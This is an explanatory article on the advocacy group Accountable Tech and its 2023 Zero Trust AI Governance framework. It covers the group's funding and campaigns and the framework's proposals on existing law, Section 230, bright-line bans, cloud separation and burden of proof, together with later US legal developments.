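# Accountable Tech, its leaders and the Zero Trust AI Governance framework

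## What was Accountable Tech, and how did it come to work on AI?

Accountable Tech was an American advocacy group that campaigned for binding rules on large technology companies, especially Facebook (Meta since 2021), Google and Twitter. Nicole Gill and Jesse Lehrich launched it in May 2020, and it closed in August 2025. For its first three years it worked mainly on social media, starting with election misinformation and later targeted advertising and children's safety. In August 2023 it turned to artificial intelligence and published the Zero Trust AI Governance framework with the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington. The framework was a set of proposals for lawmakers and regulators, based on the premise that they should not take an AI company's word that its products are safe.

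### The founders and the organisation

Both founders came from Democratic politics. Lehrich had been the foreign policy spokesman for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jesse Lehrich*, was on the team that managed the campaign's response to Russia's information operation. Gill had led national campaigns on marriage equality, taxation and health care, according to Accountable Tech's *About Our Leadership*. Gill had also been executive director of Tax March, a campaign that grew out of the 2017 protests demanding Donald Trump's tax returns.

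As executive director, Gill ran the organisation and set its strategy, while Lehrich was at first its main public voice. In the 2020 and 2021 press coverage collected in Accountable Tech's *Newsroom*, reporters quoted Lehrich far more often than Gill, and Lehrich wrote opinion pieces for the *Mercury News* and Euractiv. By 2025 Gill was making the group's statements, and Lehrich was not on its list of senior staff. The people listed were also campaigners. The chief of staff had worked at the White House and on Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, and the campaigns director had worked for Tax March and for Clinton.

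NBC News called Accountable Tech a progressive nonprofit in June 2020, and NOTUS, a Washington news site, called it "progressive-leaning" in January 2025. In December 2020 the group joined Onward Together, an organisation Hillary Clinton set up to support progressive groups after she lost the 2016 election. Accountable Tech also supported bipartisan legislation, spending $50,000 in June 2021 on advertisements for a package of antitrust bills in the House of Representatives.

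Accountable Tech was legally a project of North Fund rather than a separate organisation. North Fund is a Washington nonprofit that acts as a fiscal sponsor, meaning it handles the money, payroll and legal compliance of projects that campaign under their own names. ProPublica's *North Fund*, a summary of the fund's tax filings, classes it as a social welfare organisation. Such organisations may lobby and need not publish their donors' names, and donors get no tax deduction. North Fund took in $45 million in 2024 and spent $53.9 million, but those totals cover all its projects, so outsiders can't work out Accountable Tech's budget from them.

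Funders' records show some of Accountable Tech's funding. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, approved $100,000 for "Accountable Tech, a project of North Fund" on 1 September 2023 and another $250,000 on 4 October. Also in October, the Ford Foundation approved $200,000 for the Accountable Tech Education Fund, through a charity called the New Venture Fund. The stated purpose of the Ford grant was to organise advocates from technology, labour and climate groups around AI governance. The three grants, totalling $550,000, were approved in the two months or so after the framework appeared. This timing suggests the framework helped attract money for AI work, but the approval dates don't show when talks with the funders began.

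Conservative outlets drew attention to the arrangement. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Shape-Shifting DC Dark Money Group Disguising Liberal Campaigns Across the Country* listed Accountable Tech among several North Fund trade names and concluded that "none of these groups actually exist". The Washington Examiner's *Democratic-tied dark money network Arabella Advisors behind 'youth' tech lobbying groups* (2023) stressed that the consultancy Arabella Advisors managed the fund, and quoted the head of the conservative Capital Research Center as saying that Arabella orchestrated such campaigns for "left-wing megadonors". North Fund told the Washington Free Beacon that it gave its projects administrative support and followed all disclosure rules.

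The registration is not in dispute, since Omidyar Network's own grant list describes the group in the same way. Neither article offers evidence for the much bigger claim that donors dictated the campaigns. But the secrecy makes that claim hard to prove or rebut, which was awkward for a group that consistently demanded openness from companies. In 2022, after Accountable Tech and other groups wrote to Twitter's advertisers about Elon Musk's plan to buy the company, Musk asked who funded them, as Fox Business' *Elon Musk calls out groups pressuring major brands* reported.

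On 14 August 2025 Accountable Tech announced on the social network Bluesky that it was winding down, and it posted its last thread two weeks later. In *A message from Accountable Tech*, Gill said the group would put its efforts into Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition. The only reason Gill gave was that young people had grown up with the big platforms and ought to lead the fight against them.

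Accountable Tech already had close ties to Design It For Us, which it had created with two youth groups in March 2022 to campaign for a California law on the design of online services that children use. By 2023 Design It For Us was also a North Fund trade name. The Daily Caller News Foundation, another conservative outlet, reported that Gill sat on the campaign's advisory board and that its co-chair, Emma Lembke, had been an intern at Accountable Tech. It is less clear whether Design It For Us also took on the AI work. The achievements Gill picked out in the farewell message concerned advertising, abortion privacy and teenagers' Instagram accounts, not AI.

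### The business model as the cause of harm

Accountable Tech traced very different complaints about social media to how the companies make money. Platforms sell advertisers access to their users' attention. They collect as much personal data as they can to target ads more precisely, and the longer users stay, the more data they can collect and the more ads they can show. Software that ranks posts by how well they hold attention will tend to promote whatever provokes people, true or not. Deleting bad posts one at a time therefore cannot solve the problem, a point Lehrich made in October 2020, when Facebook banned the QAnon conspiracy movement.

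The group called this model surveillance advertising, a term it says it coined for advertising targeted with personal data that companies gather by tracking people. In March 2021 it brought together 38 organisations to call for a ban, and its *About Our Impact* says the coalition later grew to more than 50. That September, Accountable Tech filed a 65-page petition asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to prohibit the practice as an "unfair method of competition". The group argued that the model always favours the companies with the most extensive tracking, so competitors never get a fair chance.

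Gill said in November 2020 that the disinformation crisis came mostly from ordinary posts that algorithms boosted, not from paid advertisements. A ban on targeted advertising would affect those posts only indirectly, by making data less valuable. A platform that sold untargeted advertisements would still profit from keeping people on the site, so it would still have a reason to rank posts by how well they hold attention.

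Accountable Tech first dealt with AI through the ranking software, well before it worked on chatbots. In September 2020 the group and its allies asked Facebook to stop recommending groups to users until officials had certified the election results. They said Facebook's AI was steering vulnerable people towards extremists. The kind of AI that Accountable Tech worked on changed in 2023.

It used the methods of an election campaign. In June 2020, the day after Facebook employees staged a walkout over the company's handling of Trump's posts, the group bought Facebook advertisements aimed at those employees. In October it spent $250,000 on a television advertisement, shown during the final presidential debate, that used Mark Zuckerberg's remark about making his daughters proud against him. When Facebook was planning an Instagram for children under 13, the group and its partners gathered over 180,000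 signatures against it, and Facebook paused the project in September 2021. The petition was only part of the reason, as leaked internal research was also embarrassing the company at the time.

Accountable Tech commissioned polls that gave reporters something to write about. One, a survey of 1,000 registered voters in July 2020, found that 20% had a favourable view of Zuckerberg. Another, in January 2021, found that 81% favoured banning companies from collecting personal data and using it to target advertisements, while 63% favoured breaking up companies like Facebook and Google. The question about the ban, as *Wired* quoted it, did not mention any cost to users, such as having to pay for services that are now free. Support might well have been lower if it had.

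### Testing a promise: Google and abortion clinics

From its first weeks, the group attacked self-regulation, in which companies set and police their own rules and face no legal penalty for breaking them. Its early target was Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that Facebook created to review its decisions on content. Lehrich called the board a public relations tool meant to "stave off actual regulation". His criticism was about motives, but the group also produced evidence by testing companies' promises.

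The best known concerned Google. In May 2022 a leaked draft showed that the Supreme Court was about to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had protected the right to abortion nationwide. Phones record where their owners go, and prosecutors in states that banned abortion could ask for those records. In July Google pledged that when its systems identified a visit to an abortion clinic or some other sensitive places, it would delete the visit from the user's location history soon afterward.

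In Accountable Tech's experiments, testers travelled to clinics with a phone and then checked whether the visit was still in the account's location history. Google had kept the record in about 60% of cases in the first round and in four of eight experiments in a later round. Google disputed the findings and said it was keeping its promise.

With only eight trials, a single visit changes the result by 12.5 percentage points, so the 10-point drop from 60% to 50% is not evidence of improvement. Four out of eight gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84% for the true rate, which is too wide to establish how often Google kept such records across all its users.

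They do establish that deletion failed more than once. Both sides could still be right, because Google had promised to delete the visits that its systems identified. If the systems failed to recognise a clinic, the record could stay in place without breaking the letter of the pledge, but a woman whose phone had recorded the visit would be no safer. Google had written the promise and ran the software that determined when it applied. Only Google had the data to show how often deletion worked, since its critics had data from just a handful of phones.

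In May 2023 the group hired a plane to fly a banner about abortion privacy over Google's annual developer conference. It ran another small test in 2025, when five young adults from Design It For Us posed as teenagers to check the protections on Instagram's Teen Accounts. All five test accounts received content that Meta's rules should have kept out. That is enough to show that the protections can fail, but five accounts are too few to measure how common such failures are.

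### Summer 2023 and the meaning of zero trust

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary, non-binding safety commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the companies had agreed to test their systems for major risks, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity, with independent experts doing part of the testing. The companies also agreed to set up ways for people to report vulnerabilities, develop digital watermarks to help the public tell AI-generated images from real ones, and report publicly on flaws and risks, including effects on fairness and bias.

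The pledges did not specify who would carry out the audits or enforce the commitments. The Biden administration reasonably answered that it needed something immediately and that Congress would take much longer to pass a law. James Steyer, head of the children's media group Common Sense Media, was unconvinced and said that many technology companies had not kept voluntary pledges in the past. O'Brien and Miller also reported the opposite concern, that strict regulation would benefit OpenAI, Google and Microsoft because smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

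In August, more than 2,000 people publicly tested eight AI models at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. They tried to make the models produce falsehoods, reveal information they had been instructed to hide, or fail in other ways. The event let more outsiders probe the models than any company could easily match with its own staff. The White House backed it, but the companies took part voluntarily. They decided which models to submit and what to do about the faults, and no rule required them to withdraw a model that did badly.

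Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC published their framework that same month and took its name from computer security. Older corporate networks checked people on the way in and then trusted anyone inside, so an intruder with one stolen password could go almost anywhere. Under zero trust, a system trusts no user or device by default. It checks identity and permission at every request, wherever the request comes from, and grants only the access the task needs.

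The framework applies that idea to AI companies. Regulators would not presume that a company's product is safe or that its internal checks work, and the company would have to prove that its systems are not harmful. The comparison with network security fits this starting assumption but is weaker when it comes to verification. A network can check a password in a fraction of a second because it has a stored record to compare it with. No such record exists for a language model's safety, so a regulator would first have to decide what counts as proof and who checks it.

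## Which laws would the framework enforce, and what would it ban?

Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) rests on three principles. Governments should start by vigorously enforcing existing laws, because AI is already causing harm. New rules should be bright-line rules, which state plainly what companies may not do and leave little to case-by-case judgement. Companies should carry the burden of proof at every stage of a system's life.

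The three groups based their case against self-regulation on AI companies' behavior. Companies had published ethical principles and then cut their ethics teams, ignored internal warnings and become less open as competition grew. Executives called for regulation in public while, the groups said, lobbying privately against rules with real consequences. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, for example, managing director Sarah Myers West said OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation by asking for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

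A more recent case supports the groups' argument. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier, and staff had reviewed and banned it. The company did not tell the police, because it judged that the activity fell below its own threshold for reporting. It has since revised its criteria and says it would now report the same activity. In CIVICUS's *AI Governance* (2026), the Harvard research fellow Caio Machado pointed out that OpenAI could change the threshold again, and that no independent body can review its decisions or penalise it for breaking the pledge. Machado also warned that an overly broad law might lead companies to report people who were only writing fiction or describing a fear.

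Some industry leaders now want something between self-regulation and a government regulator. In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, answered that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress, under a government agency's supervision. An AI version would have no such laws or supervision unless Congress acted first.

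### Enforcing existing law

The framework lists seven statutes that agencies should apply to decisions made by computer programs as they would to decisions made by people. The statutes cover matters such as voting, housing, credit, pay and disability. For example, a landlord who turns away tenants because of their race breaks the same law whether a clerk or a computer program does the screening.

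The best-known test in employment is a private lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*. A job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, alleging discrimination by age, race and disability. According to AI Law Wiki, the court conditionally certified the age claims as a collective action in May 2025, which allows other older applicants to join.

In April 2025, however, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Few AI tools contain an explicit instruction to discriminate, so this doctrine is often the most practical way to challenge them. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were both challenging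 Colorado's AI law in court.

On consumer protection, the groups praised the FTC for making companies delete algorithms trained on ill-gotten data. The FTC did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Requiring a company to delete the algorithm as well as the data prevents it from keeping a product it built by breaking the law. The FTC used the remedy again in December 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters, and banned the chain from using the technology for five years. Both systems were small compared with a large language model. Deleting a large language model would destroy far more value, and a court might well be reluctant to order that if only a small part of the training data was ill-gotten.

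In September 2024 the agency announced five cases against businesses that had made deceptive claims about AI or used it to deceive. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside its order in one of those cases, against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. The agency cited the Trump administration's AI policy.

The FTC then turned to the largest developers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported an investigation of both companies amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. This is close to what the groups had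 asked for in 2023, but a subpoena only gathers information, and none of the coverage attributes the FTC's action to the framework.

Some states have gone further and sued OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Florida had brought a similar case in June, which a federal judge later returned to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends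 Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

None of these deception claims requires a special AI statute. But deception law penalizes companies for delivering less than they promise, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, without making its product any safer.

Competition law has produced less. The groups wanted the FTC and the Justice Department to use all their existing powers against practices such as tying one product to another. The FTC's biggest case against a technology company, which accused Meta of monopolising social networking, failed in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). It was not about AI, but it showed how hard it is to win a monopoly case when the market changes during years of litigation.

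### Section 230 and chatbots

Section 230 is the US law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The groups argued that the law does not cover generative AI, and noted that the lawmakers who wrote it had taken the same view. The reasoning is that a chatbot composes its answer, and the statute counts anyone who helps create content, even in part, as a provider of it. The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote and what the user typed.

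Congress has not settled whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in June 2023 to deny AI companies the law's immunity, but another senator blocked it that December. No court had ruled on the question as of October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* nonetheless calls it "generally acknowledged" that the law does not apply.

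The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for libel after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme, and OpenAI defended the suit without invoking Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI did so because it could win on other grounds, while a loss on Section 230 would have set a damaging precedent. OpenAI won in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent.

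Plaintiffs have also found ways to avoid Section 230. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her teenage son, who had become obsessed with a chatbot, killed himself. Her lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed because the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that the First Amendment barred it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She treated the chatbot as a product and did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The parties settled in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

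Other courts may disagree. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported.

The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs than Section 230. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that it protects chatbot output, which would probably defeat most injury claims, including those for negligence. Without that protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders, an example from Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The framework does not discuss the First Amendment, so even complete success on Section 230 would not establish all the liability its authors wanted.

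A German court has accepted the groups' underlying reasoning, though under different law. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of links.

### Do old laws fit AI?

Enforcing existing law is the framework's least controversial demand. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* found broad agreement on it among academics and companies, but called its practical meaning "murky". The R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, also wants AI policy to build on existing powers, sector by sector, but as a substitute for a new regulatory structure. The three groups behind the framework saw it as a first step.

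Ramzanali and Lenhart think heavy reliance on old laws does damage, because each time governments stretch a law written for another industry, the next problem becomes harder to solve. They call this "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for the extra work that quick fixes in software create later. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, which gave the public little chance to see or contest the reasons. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with its own powers over safety testing, competition and data.

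The framework partly anticipates this complaint. It says to "start" with existing laws, and most of its other demands need new legislation. The groups behind it were warier of a new agency, and counted industry's requests for one among its delaying tactics. CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public* reported that Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC who co-wrote the framework, said the groups weren't endorsing a new regulator. More than three years later, Congress had created no such agency and the states were suing under consumer law. That supports the groups on timing, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fit, because a court can decide whether an advertisement misled parents without deciding how much testing a model needs before release.

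### Bright lines instead of audits

The groups preferred flat bans because regulators can enforce them easily. To enforce a ban on employers using emotion recognition, an inspector only has to show that an employer used it. If employers were instead required to manage the technology's risks, both sides could argue for years about whether an employer had managed them well enough.

The groups also distrusted regimes that rely mainly on audits. Companies may audit themselves or hire a vendor, and a vendor that wants repeat business has a motive to be lenient. Large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, and they can show a favourable audit to a regulator who suspects a violation. The groups objected to using audits in place of rules, but elsewhere in the framework they call for third-party audits by bodies that are independent of the company and have full access to its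 data.

The Zero Trust AI Governance framework would ban five uses of AI outright. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some of the same practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Practice the framework would ban | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition, or using biometrics to infer psychological states | Illegal at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
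| Predictive policing | Illegal where a forecast that a person will offend rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Remote biometric identification, including facial recognition in public spaces | Live use by police illegal, with exceptions such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
| Social scoring | Illegal where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
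| Fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers | Legal, but in the "high-risk" class that requires human oversight |

The framework has no obvious role in the overlap, because the European Commission had already proposed bans on social scoring and live facial recognition in April 2021. Congress has not passed a comparable list of bans. In July 2026, Senator Ed Markey put forward a package of bills covering biased algorithms and workplace surveillance, but Stan (2026) called its politics "brutal" in *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*.

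Europe's exceptions show where a flat ban would catch harmless or useful uses of AI. Read literally, a ban on inferring psychological states covers a camera that warns a distracted lorry driver and software that helps an autistic person read faces. A ban on facial recognition in public spaces would stop police from using it to look for a kidnapped child. A flat ban can also be easy to evade. An employer could get around a ban on fully automated dismissals by having a manager click "approve" on every dismissal the software recommends, which would change little for the workers.

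The groups did not address these points in the framework, but their reasoning suggests an answer. Companies can dispute the scope of every exception, and an agency with few staff will lose many of those disputes. Losing some useful applications may be acceptable if the ban works. This argument is persuasive for social scoring, which few people would miss. It is weaker for emotion recognition, where a short exception for medicine and safety would save most of the useful cases and still leave a rule that an inspector could apply.

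The framework also sets bright-line rules for data. Companies could collect or process sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a product or service that the person had requested. The groups would prohibit most secondary uses of personal data and its disclosure to third parties. They would also ban surveillance advertising and the collection of biometric data in education, workplaces, housing and hiring. For AI, the limit on secondary use matters most, because a company that holds private messages in order to deliver them could not train a model on them. The groups expected this to help competition too, because they attributed the dominance of the largest companies mainly to their stores of data.

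Zero Trust AI Governance takes its definition of sensitive data from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that cleared a House committee in 2022 but never got a full House vote. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. Maryland has come closest to the framework's demand. Its law, in force since October 2025, limits sensitive data to what is strictly necessary for a requested service and bans its sale.

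### Separating cloud computing from AI

The framework's most radical demand is structural separation, a ban on owning both essential infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. It would bar dominant cloud providers from owning, or holding a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI products. Training and running a large model takes enormous computing power, and the groups said Amazon, Google and Microsoft had captured the $500 billion market for renting it. All three also sell AI or have invested in companies that do. Such a provider can favour its own product over a customer's. The groups argued that it also has a reason to release products before they are ready, because winning users first also brings business to its cloud.

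They cited railroads, banking and telecommunications as precedents without naming particular laws. The railroad example probably refers to a 1906 law that barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced. Without the law, a railroad that owned coal mines could overcharge rival mines or leave them short of wagons. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that the law allowed railroads to own shares in coal companies, which weakened it badly. The framework's phrase "beneficial interest" would close that gap. In banking, US law keeps banks out of most other lines of business, partly so that they have no reason to refuse loans to a competitor. In telecommunications, the local telephone companies created by the 1984 break-up of AT&T's monopoly could not sell long-distance service.

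The comparison with railroads is imperfect because a mine often had only one rail line to use, while an AI developer can choose among several cloud providers. But switching among the three largest would not remove the conflict of interest, since each has its own stake in AI.

Separation could also cut developers off from money and computing power. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. Under the framework, both would have to sell their stakes, and Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models. The Justice Department faced this problem after winning its search monopoly case against Google. In November 2024, it asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies. Anthropic, in which Google held a stake, objected that this would help OpenAI and Microsoft. The department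 dropped the request in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

The best reply is that separation forbids only ownership, so cloud companies and AI developers could still trade. A cloud company with no AI product of its own would still want to rent out its machines, and would have less reason to favour one customer. OpenAI has since signed large computing contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave, so developers have other suppliers. Developers would find it harder to replace the investment, especially if they spend far more than they earn. Separation also would not end the race that the groups blamed for unsafe releases, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would still compete.

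No US authority has adopted the idea. In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it costly for developers to switch clouds and give the cloud company sensitive information about its partner, but they did not propose separation. In a private suit, ChatGPT users accuse Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

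### Reception

The groups released the framework on 10 August 2023, the day before public AI testing was due at DEF CON. In the press release, Accountable Tech (2023) quoted Lehrich as calling it a "fiction" that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate. The cybersecurity publication CyberScoop described the framework as part of a wider push by advocacy groups to influence an executive order the White House was preparing. The conservative site The Blaze focused on who was behind the framework, under the headline *Left-wing dark money group pushes for AI regulations on unaccountable Big Tech*, but also quoted the proposals at some length.

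Barack Obama gave the framework its most prominent mention when he included it in a reading list on AI on 3 November 2023, four days after President Biden signed the executive order (EPIC, 2023). Obama described the list as "a range of viewpoints", so he was recommending that people read the framework, not endorsing its bans.

Policy specialists have also used the framework. NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, quoted its passage on the burden of proof in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared five American proposals for governing AI. They chose the framework as their example from civil society, partly because its attention to consumer safety and competition set it apart from the other four. They explicitly did not judge the merits of any of the proposals.

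## How would companies have to prove that their AI is not harmful?

An American company can usually release an AI system without showing anyone that it is safe. If the system hurts people, a regulator or a victim has to discover the harm, trace its cause and prove it. The framework's third principle would put the burden of proof on the company, both before release and throughout the product's use. Accountable Tech and its partners argued that enforcement agencies had too few resources to do this work, and that victims should not have to do it.

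### Duties before and after release

Before release, a company would have to document how it had looked for reasonably foreseeable harms and what it proposed to do about them. It would also have to show that it had complied with the law throughout development and that the product worked as advertised. The tests would vary with the product, since a tool for detecting early signs of disease and a general-purpose language model can go wrong in different ways.

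Every system would also have to meet the five principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the Biden White House published in 2022. The principles are safety and effectiveness, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Regulators could demand more tests, inspections or changes before approving a system. After approval, a public version of all the documentation would go into a federal database.

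Once the product was on sale, the company would assess its effects on civil rights and data privacy every year. Third-party auditors would check those assessments, with full access to the data and to the system's API, the interface through which other software uses it. The public could read the assessments in a central repository. The company would also have to provide an easy way to complain and swiftly report any serious risks it found. It would tell users when they were dealing with AI, what the system was for, what its main parameters were and, where possible, how to opt out or reach a person.

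Developers of generative AI would also have to follow standards for certifying where media came from and whether AI had made or altered it. The groups admitted that these standards were "far from a panacea". The framework would ban some uses of generative AI, including sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, deceiving people to stop them voting, and impersonating someone to defraud others. These bans apply to what people do with a model, and the groups did not explain how far its developer would be responsible.

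### The comparison with new drugs

The groups used drug approval as a model. A drug company screens thousands of compounds and tests the few promising ones on animals. It then needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try a drug on people. After three phases of clinical trials, the company can apply to sell the drug, and FDA reviewers decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. The company must then label the drug properly, monitor it and apply again before making any significant change.

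According to the groups, roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. Companies abandon most of the others before the FDA makes a final decision, often because a trial has shown that the drug doesn't work. The duty to produce evidence therefore stops more drugs than the agency's decision does, which supports the groups' case.

They added that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", and that AI oversight would have to be faster and more flexible. But they still wanted strong requirements before release, and wrote of regulators giving "approval".

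### A screening tool for job applicants

Under the framework, software that scores applicants from their CVs and ranks them for an employer could go on to testing. A version that analysed faces in video interviews would be illegal from the start, because the framework bans biometric data in hiring.

The developer would first list the foreseeable harms. For example, software trained on past hiring decisions might mark people down for gaps in employment, which would hurt women who had taken time off to raise children. To check, the developer could run the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. If it shortlisted 300 men and 210 women, the women's selection rate would be 70% of the men's. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a figure below 80% as evidence of discrimination, so this developer would have to fix the tool or justify the gap.

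Showing that the tool works is harder. The developer would need evidence that people with high scores do the job better than people with low scores, but employers rarely hire low scorers, so they rarely learn how those applicants would have done. A proper trial would need an employer willing to hire some applicants regardless of score, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo.

If a regulator approved the hiring tool, a rejected applicant's lawyer could look up its test results in the federal database. Each year, independent auditors could give the tool pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name. They might find problems the developer missed, because one employer's applicants can differ a lot from the developer's test group.

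The duty to give notice fits this case badly because the framework requires notices to "users", and the user here is the employer. The applicant, who may have filled in an ordinary web form, has more need to know. The AI Now Institute, which co-wrote the framework, later drew attention to this problem in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which distinguishes the users who buy an AI system from the "subjects" on whom they use it. The subjects often have much less power. The AI Bill of Rights would probably fill the gap, since its principle of notice covers anyone affected by an automated system.

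The ban on fully automated hiring would still apply however well the tool did in tests. An employer could use the ranking to help a recruiter who reads the applications, but could not let the software choose someone and send the offer. Many employers would want a middle option, in which the software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter chooses from the other 100. The recruiter would make the hire, but no human would have considered the 900. The framework doesn't settle whether that counts as fully automated, which is one of the most important questions for a screening tool.

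### Who would approve, and by what standard?

The groups did not say which body would give approval. They were wary of creating a new agency, and an existing one would need far more money. The AI Now Institute put the FDA's budget at $7.2 billion in 2024, while the FTC had $430 million in 2023.

"Zero Trust AI Governance" also doesn't set a threshold for "not harmful". Taken literally, the phrase would rule out every large language model, since all of them sometimes produce falsehoods. It would also rule out many drugs, such as chemotherapy, which is poisonous but which the FDA approves because the benefits outweigh the harm. The framework mentions this weighing when it describes drug approval but leaves it out of its own principle. AI Now called for it in 2024, arguing that AI will always carry potential harms, so regulators need evidence of benefits too.

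Testing also can't prove that harm never happens. If a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and none goes wrong, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day could still fail up to 100,000 times a day. This estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

General-purpose models make this especially difficult. A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease, and agrees with the FDA beforehand on an "end point", the measurable outcome that will show whether the drug works. A language model has no such defined use, since the same model may write code, discuss a divorce and sort job applications. The AI Now Institute therefore concluded that FDA-style review suits finished applications much better than the models they are built on. For those models, it wanted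 at least clear documentation, including of the training data, and suggested that regulators look to how financial regulation handles risks to the whole system.

That division would work for the screening tool, whose developer would seek approval for one use and rely on documents from whoever built the underlying model. It works less well for ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells directly to the public for almost any purpose, so a regulator would have no narrower application to review.

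The US government ran into the same difficulty in 2026. In May, President Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of releasing models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The executive order that followed was much weaker. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, and Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licence. In July, the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, again ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026)).

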